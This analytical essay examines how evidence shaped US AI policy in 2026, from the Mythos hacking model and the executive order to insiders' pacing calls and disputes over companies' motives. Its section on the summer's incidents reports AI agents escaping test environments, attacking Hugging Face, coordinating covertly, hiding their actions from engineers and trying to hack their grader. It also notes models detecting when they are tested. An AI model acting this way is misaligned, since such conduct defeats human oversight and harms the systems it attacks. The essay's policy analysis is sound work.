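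Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm whatever its source, the most neglected defence. Measures that build resilience usually have other benefits too. Suppose a programme to repair insecure software costs 10 and would prevent half of a possible loss of 100 from AI-assisted attacks. Its action threshold, the probability of that loss above which the programme is worth its cost, is 20%. If the repairs also prevent losses of 8 from ordinary criminals, the net cost is 2 and the threshold falls to 4%. Someone who distrusts every forecast about AI may then still find the programme worth doing. Resilience helps less if people cannot withstand the AI itself, which is the scenario that worries the signatories of the extinction statement.

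### What evidence reaches American regulators

American federal agencies usually have to invite public comments when they consider a new rule. Critics have feared that AI companies would use this process to overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else could match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, excluded short submissions, mass campaigns and some others, and used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

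Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which usually represent the same industries, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and relied more on legal and government documents. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Commenters of every kind cited them, so a regulator who accepted only peer-reviewed work would exclude much of the recent research on AI.

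Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the fear that industry overwhelms officials with information. They also see a conflict in companies calling for evidence-based policy while citing little evidence themselves. The criticism is fair, but citations are only a rough measure of evidence, because a company may describe its own systems from first-hand knowledge and a university may cite ten papers that have little to do with the rule. The study does not measure whether officials changed their minds, and it does not cover lobbying or testimony to Congress, where industry has a much larger advantage.

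The results are also consistent with Casper and colleagues' worry that AI companies hold the evidence regulators most need, such as failed safety tests and internal reports of strange behaviour. Companies have no duty to include this evidence in public comments, and better-referenced comments from universities cannot replace it.

### Harms that cannot be proved in time

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that focusing on existing evidence neglects harms without precedent. This problem is less serious for some dangers, because a safe demonstration can provide visible proof of them.

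| Danger | Evidence available before serious harm | Whether visible proof can come in time |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, deepfakes, biased decisions | Many small cases | Yes, if somebody records them |
| Attacks on software | Tests on practice systems | Often, if defenders have time to make repairs |
| Help with a biological weapon | Tests of separate steps | Only in part, because the complete proof would be an attack |
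| Gradual loss of human skills | Trends that may have other causes | Probably not before people depend on the AI |
| Loss of control over a very capable AI | Misbehaviour by weaker models | Perhaps never, if people could not regain control |

For the last three dangers, a government that insists on complete proof in practice accepts the first disaster or a slow decline. It can still ask for partial evidence. For example, a model is more likely to deceive its testers if the danger of a stronger model escaping human control is real than if it is not, so such deception is evidence of the danger, though not proof. The strength of that evidence is open to argument, and people can debate it before a disaster occurs.

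Some sceptics would give these dangers a lower priority because the evidence is thin. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks AI risks partly by their evidence, with job losses and the concentration of power on an observable first level and misaligned superintelligence on a speculative second level. It argues that attention to the second level distracts from the first. Attention is limited, so this is a real problem. But a ranking by present evidence will always put dangers whose proof arrives late at the bottom, however large they are. Such a ranking can also go out of date. The paper says the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, has gone sixty years without empirical validation. Less than a year later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The idea requires such a speedup as its first step, though the speedup is not itself an explosion.

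Requiring proof of a danger before regulating works best for hacking, because a tester can have a model search a copy of a real program and count the flaws it finds without harming anyone. Officials who accept only demonstrated capabilities can then act before attacks begin, provided the developer runs the test, shows them the result and holds the model back long enough for others to repair their software.

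## What one demonstrated capability changed, April to July 2026

Anthropic did much of this in April 2026 with its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. It briefed American officials and withheld the model from the public while other companies fixed flaws. The US government had spent more than a year playing down warnings about AI, so its reaction bears on an older dispute about whether anything short of a disaster can convince people that a danger from AI is real.

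### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it common knowledge that AGI was near. He began with an experiment in which people sat still in a smoke-filled room because nobody else moved. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people who ignore smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He thinks this is because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

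His argument can be expressed as a threshold, the probability of danger above which a person acts. Suppose that leaving a building does 1 unit of harm in wasted time, staying in a fire does 100, and the embarrassment of walking out alone adds 9 to the harm of leaving. Someone who sees smoke and thinks there is a 5% chance of fire will stay, because his threshold is 10%. An alarm that suggests only a 2% chance will get him out if it removes the embarrassment, because his threshold then falls to 1%. Expecting ridicule for taking AI seriously raises an official's threshold in the same way.

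Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to remain open to dispute. When Deep Blue won at chess, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, and they could conclude the same about any later milestone. He did not trust experts to recognise when AGI was close either, pointing out that Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Most of them thought AGI was very distant, but after a silence only two gave answers, both hesitant.

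Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard's case for MIRI, replied that even real fire alarms seldom work this way (Grace, 2021). She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed seated while a fire alarm rang. She also cited a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. These examples are hand-picked, and orderly evacuations are rarely filmed, but they show that an alarm can fail to make people leave.

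In Grace's view, people usually respond to danger gradually. Evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to speak. She agreed that fear of looking scared slows this process but did not think it stops the process.

Other people hope for a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that makes a danger visible to the public and to governments. "The Lemoine Effect", a companion essay to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that early incidents may dull concern instead. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time better technology makes the concern reasonable, people have learned to ignore it. The essay also warns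 that governments might respond to a warning shot in a confused way.

A more hopeful argument is that politicians may not need a disaster to act. With most technologies, they could wait for the first accident because it was unlikely to kill them. If they come to believe that a single AI accident could kill everyone, they may treat AI as they would a hostile power preparing for war. The United States committed to the atomic bomb before anyone had produced a chain reaction, which supports this argument, although Roosevelt also had an enemy who might build one first. But many people change their minds about a danger only after something has made it vivid.

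The Mythos Preview case shows how a sceptical government behaved once it had visible proof, but it cannot settle the whole dispute. Yudkowsky was writing about AGI, while Mythos Preview demonstrated one dangerous skill, which people could see without anyone suffering an attack.

### Washington before the demonstration

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to test powerful models for safety and share the results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and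 Innovation (CAISI).

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would have left companies largely free to develop AI as they wished. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, it still called for agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

There was already evidence that AI could be used for hacking. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly thirty targets, with AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all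 cyberattack*. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold.

Some American officials predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI would plateau. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI plan, described their change of mind in The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) and said the administration "was not prepared to deal with this".

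### Evidence that others could check

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples that developers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

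Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Software developers could confirm each flaw that Anthropic reported to them, which made the reports stronger evidence than the company's word alone. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes separate tests, in which Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

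These networks had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. Officials now had very strong evidence that the model could find flaws and attack weak systems, but they still had to judge how much harm would follow.

### From private warnings to a presidential order

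Senior officials heard about Anthropic's Mythos model before the public did. On 29 March Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning them that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading AI and security companies a week before Anthropic announced the model.

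*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes a call in April, after a White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance. He feared that local governments could not handle attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The two reports give slightly different dates and participants, but probably refer to the same call. If so, a private briefing helped to alarm the vice president before Anthropic had shown anything publicly. Nobody outside the government knows how much of Anthropic's evidence the briefing contained.

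The government's first response was quick but uneven. On 7 April Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called bank leaders to an urgent meeting, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports. Ten days later the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other agencies were already using the model by 21 April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, still had no access to it.

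By early May the White House was considering an order for the government to review new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that some officials wanted the government to have early access to models but no power to block them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May to let CAISI test their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120.

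Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the planned review to the approval of new drugs, and Wiles publicly rebuked him. The draft order was milder than his comparison suggested. It asked companies to submit models voluntarily, up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, while company executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He said he did not want to obstruct America's lead over China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the postponement to late lobbying by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, feared that voluntary review would work like a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg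 had an interest in the outcome because both ran companies developing advanced models, though that doesn't make the worry about a later president wrong.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shortened the review period before a company shares a model with its trusted partners to at most 30 days. Participation is voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and it expressly created no licensing requirement.

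A national security memorandum followed on 5 June. It told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster but test it rigorously, and to make sure that no supplier could switch off a system they depended on.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

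The trigger was apparently a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's return and fallout* says that Amazon researchers had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could have given the same help. If so, the two models added little risk, and suspending them did little good. But Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

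On 26 June, Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected American organisations only. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

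The Internet Governance Project (2026), a critic of government control over AI releases, argues that Commerce did what the order of 2 June had promised not to do. The order stated only that it did not itself authorise compulsory licensing, and Commerce used its existing powers over exports. But a company reading the order would have had little reason to expect that the government might withdraw a model from its customers ten days later.

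### The limits of the change

Visible proof changed what officials paid attention to within weeks. It changed companies' legal duties hardly at all.

| | Before Mythos Preview | At the start of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading officials' view** | Public dismissal of safety fears | Open concern about AI-assisted hacking |
| **Testing before release** | CAISI agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements with three more companies, and a voluntary federal framework due by 1 August |
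| **Cyber defence** | No shared clearinghouse for flaws found by AI | An order to create one, and to help hospitals, banks and utilities get better tools |
| **Duty to test models** | No general federal duty | No general federal duty |
| **Biological weapons and loss of control** | Outside the administration's main concerns | Outside the new review, which measures hacking ability |

Even the voluntary measures depended on details the order left open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the order provided no new money for the clearinghouse.

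The narrow scope is harder to defend than the voluntary approach. On 10 June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. The government's review measured only the first. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which could also help with AI research. Someone surprised by the model's progress in hacking therefore had some reason to raise their estimate of other dangers, though much less than direct evidence would give.

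Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the evidence. Sacks said on a podcast that the threat was not existential as long as people used the new tools to improve their defences. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering". In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, an industry insider called Anthropic's warnings a hype machine. The government acted without waiting for them to agree, which fits Grace's account better than a theory in which everyone waits for an alarm before acting.

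The Lemoine effect was also weaker than it might have been. Senior officials took Anthropic seriously despite OpenAI's false alarm over GPT-2 seven years earlier, but only after much stronger evidence, and only about the danger that evidence concerned. It is unknown whether a weaker demonstration of some other danger would overcome the same habit of dismissal.

### Other pressures on the White House

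The administration had other reasons to act. Polls showed that many Americans feared for their jobs and disliked the data centres being built near them. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter in May asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favoured government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

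Public opinion explains the timing poorly, because voters were already uneasy about AI when the White House published its permissive framework in March. The content of the June order is also much more likely if Mythos prompted the order than if the polls did. The order named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that needed better cyber defences, almost the same list that had worried Vance on the call. An administration responding to polls would probably have done something about jobs, children or electricity bills. The polls may still have helped to revive the order after the lobbying in May.

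Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon explains the memorandum of 5 June better than Mythos does. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects this dispute with the memorandum's rules against suppliers that try to control how the government uses their products. These rules could well have appeared without Mythos.

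Agencies also wanted the model for themselves. The NSA was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House said it worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both government users and a larger group of companies. Officials therefore wanted to control Mythos partly to have a powerful tool and keep it from China. A government with that motive would restrict foreigners' access first, as Commerce did in June, and would have less reason to require American companies to test for other dangers.

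Another possible motive was fear for the state's own secrets. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems it faced within hours (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*). No agency has publicly confirmed this, and Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) says it happened in a testing exercise. If officials had such results by May, they would have seen a threat to themselves, which the more hopeful theory says politicians need. Warner's public remark cannot itself have caused the order, because he made it nine days later.

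### The price of improvising

Trump's officials had removed some of the tools they needed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Biden's order had included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect companies' results from attempts to make their models misbehave. If the order had stayed in force, officials might have followed the rise in hacking ability from one model to the next instead of learning about it in a private warning. But the scheme might still have missed the jump, since Mythos Preview exceeded even the British institute's faster estimate of the trend.

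Preparation would have helped most with deciding which agency did what. In May the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were still competing to lead the testing. CAISI had experience evaluating models, but its staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced hacking expertise. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that funding cuts and political battles had complicated the response. A government could have settled these matters a year earlier, at little cost even if no model like Mythos had ever appeared.

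The June suspension did more direct harm. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had just been offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Defenders in allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Chatham House also argues that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence available to everyone. The British institute had published one of the most informative tests of Mythos Preview. Commerce could have asked Anthropic beforehand and learned that the company had no way to separate foreign users from American ones.

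The improvised measures had some merit. The suspension lasted 18 days, and a government that suspects a serious flaw in a widely used model may have to act before it can explain itself. A permanent licensing law passed in a hurry in April could have done more damage and been much harder to reverse. But a prepared government could also have acted quickly and temporarily, with written grounds for a suspension, a way to exempt defenders and a date for review.

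One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. American officials had not practised for a model like Mythos. The new testing framework was due on 1 August, 116 days after Anthropic's announcement. At the rate the British institute estimated in February, AI's hacking ability would have grown by about 75% in that time.

They had those months partly because Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back, which no federal law required it to do. OpenAI had a model of nearly the same ability within weeks, and it also released its model only to selected users. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were then about seven months behind. If the first company to reach this level had offered its model to everyone, attackers would have had it while the White House was still arguing over the draft order.

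## Insiders' warnings and the government's answer, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026 the American government was taking AI-assisted hacking seriously. The next warnings were much broader, and many came from employees of AI companies. On 9 July, the group behind "AI 2027" called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a more cautious request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

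An early version of the statement listed 1,171 signatories. The list had grown to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI.

According to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Asking to keep that option open requires much less proof than asking for a pause. A government that thought the danger unlikely could still fund research into how countries might verify a slowdown, just as Tizard doubted the atomic bomb but still supported a small committee.

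The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so their employees risked little by signing. Nobody counted the employees who read it and disagreed. Some of the personal comments are more informative. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock, even though he had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and so should have been hard to surprise.

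### The summer's incidents

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

The more serious case was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI published a report on it, and METR and Redwood Research published another. According to Carson's (2026) summary of their findings in *The people building the most powerful AI*, hundreds of agents worked together to escape their test environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and tried to hide what they had done from OpenAI's engineers. Carson runs an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, and some of his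 language is dramatic, but the central facts come from the two investigations.

OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could investigate, and when. A company with that much control would normally use it to look better, so findings this embarrassing are credible. The restrictions may also have kept the investigators from finding worse problems.

The attack was a warning shot. AI agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack, so after July sceptics could no longer say that this had never happened. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so people could also take the incident as a sign that such failures are manageable. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work, which suggests that they would break rules to get a better score. That is far from showing that AI will try to seize power, but a more capable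 system with the same tendency could do far more damage.

### One resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

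Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years in all. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested. Giving them up made it harder to argue that he was promoting the company. He kept his OpenAI shares, which a real slowdown would probably make less valuable, so he had a financial reason not to speak.

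His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that his claim is true. He disclosed no hidden accident or secret test result. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps later. He did describe one present problem from first-hand experience, saying that models knowing when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact". Otherwise, he was reporting a belief that many of his colleagues shared and drawing his own conclusion from it.

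Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Stanciuc (2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI would kill humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, though this is a personal judgment, with the weaknesses of any such figure. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet deserves more weight than a general warning, because a company gains little when the person in charge of solving a safety problem says this.

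Members of Congress from both parties voiced alarm, Axios reports. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

### The chief executives agree

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the current models,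 so an extra year or two would be worthwhile.

Amodei also feared that in six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If this does not happen, the forecast will be hard to grade, because he said only that agents could do it and because better safeguards might have prevented it.

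His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this step. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, he wanted an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed. He later said that by pacing he did not mean stopping, and that AI progress would still be rapid but slower than it otherwise could be. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that promise without knowing how fast the company would have gone if it had not made it.

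Some insiders thought the proposal far too weak. Dan Selsam, a researcher who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, warned that more careful pacing would not limit the long-term risk enough, because models were becoming too aware of their situation for anyone to test them properly.

### "Hoax" and "conspiracy"

President Trump answered on 14 September in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

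Three months earlier, his administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models over a security concern. A government can fear hackers with AI tools and still dismiss the idea of AI acting on its own, so the two positions are less contradictory than they sound. But AI agents did act on their own in the July attack, and calling the idea a "hoax" does not explain that.

Trump's remark about China contains a serious argument. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States could lose its lead, with military and commercial consequences. The signatories of the July statement accepted this, which is why they asked for an international effort. A slowdown might benefit China, which is a reason to design it carefully, but this is not evidence that the people asking for one are working for China.

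David Sacks, who had left his White House job but still co-chaired the president's science council, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Sacks also co-hosts the podcast "All-In". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the show's hosts spent much of an episode portraying the alarm as an organised "doomer" campaign.

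The timing fits this suspicion. A resignation, an essay by the head of the same company and support from his main rival all came within a week, two months before the midterm elections. But people who had learned about the same attack in July and read the same investigation in late August might also speak up within days of one another once somebody had started. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, which could mean that the companies had prepared a campaign or that they were worried.

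Sacks made a better argument when he told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so without asking anyone's permission. Vice President JD Vance similarly said that people who believe they are building Frankenstein's monster should stop.

The companies' usual answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. To use invented numbers, suppose that each of two companies gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, but if only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each company then does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). A company's refusal to be the only one to slow down is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't believe its own warning.

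But the answer excuses less than the companies sometimes imply. If a company's leaders really think that a race has a substantial chance of killing everyone, themselves included, winning it must be worth less to them than the 4 in the example. Some precautions also work when only one company takes them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April without waiting for OpenAI, and any company can watch its own agents more closely.

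### The suspicion of motives since 2023

Suspicion of the companies' motives predates Sacks, and many who share it are critics of the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, traces it to two open letters of 2023, the call for a pause (which Musk and other executives backed but did not observe) and the statement about extinction. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, concerned about documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the Act.

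He contrasts this with the tobacco companies, which kept asking for more evidence of present harm. He says AI companies talk about enormous future harm to make present harm look small and to make themselves look like the only people who can control the technology.

Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings were useful to the companies, but not that the companies invented them. He doubts there was a secret agreement and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. His account of the AI Act is also incomplete. Lawmakers added the Act's rules on systemic risk during the same negotiations, so attention to future dangers gave the largest developers legal duties they might otherwise have escaped.

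By September 2026 critics had proposed several motives, and each explains some of the facts better than others.

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that they are advertising. Sceptics have long taken them that way, because a company that says its product could overthrow civilisation is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. This explains vague talk of superhuman systems fairly well, but it does not explain why OpenAI would want customers to know that its agents had attacked another firm and tried to hide the evidence. A business that is thinking of giving those agents access to its own files is unlikely to find this reassuring. However, OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the attack, because Hugging Face could have reported it.

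Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their position, which economists call regulatory capture. There is some support for this in Amodei's essay, which says a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leaders stay ahead. Trump made the opposite argument, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to criticize their business sense, but if he was right about the cost, they were speaking against their own interest, which made their warnings more credible.

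The third suspicion concerns money and elections. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that to some critics the executives' essays and posts appeared aimed at winning over investors before the listings and the midterms. Telling investors that the company ought to grow more slowly seems unlikely to raise its share price, though a reputation for responsibility may well be worth something to them. Amodei had also been giving similar warnings for years before the planned listing.

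People who defend the warnings often cite the agreement among rivals, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely and Musk had no obvious reason to help Amodei. That agreement is good evidence against the idea that one company was trying to hurt another, but it does not rule out regulatory capture, because companies that wanted to limit competition would also agree with one another.

### Costs to the warners and interests on the other side

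Warnings from individual employees are harder to explain as sales pitches or attempts to gain a monopoly. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and they posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Their statement does not establish why they were fired, but other employees who speak about safety may believe they are risking their jobs. David Robinson, a leader of OpenAI's safety team who had recently resigned, said publicly that he was worried about letting the companies police themselves. Neither he nor Coxon stood to profit from rules that protected a former employer, unless he still held shares in it that rose as a result.

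People who reassured the public also had a stake in the outcome. Jensen Huang, who called the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, whose chips would be in less demand if AI development slowed. Sacks has supported a campaign operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI policy and punish candidates who want tougher regulation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so any president would have had reason to fear a slowdown.

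Anyone who discounts a warning because of the speaker's interests should therefore discount a reassurance in the same way. After both are discounted, most of what remains is evidence that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. In the autumn of 2026, that was mainly the record of the July attack.

### What voters believed

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, collected several American polls from the week of Trump's posts.

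| What respondents thought | Share |
|---|---|
| AI executives are "telling the truth about real dangers" | 60% of voters, 65% of swing voters |
| The US should slow AI development for the sake of safety, "even if that means China gets ahead of us" | 60% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to cause mass unemployment | 80% |

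Hashim and colleagues give no sample sizes and quote only parts of the questions, so small differences between these figures mean little. The phrase "telling the truth about real dangers" combines two claims, that the dangers exist and that the executives are honest about them, and the result would depend heavily on the alternative respondents were offered. The result on slowing down is more persuasive because the question included the main drawback and most people accepted it anyway.

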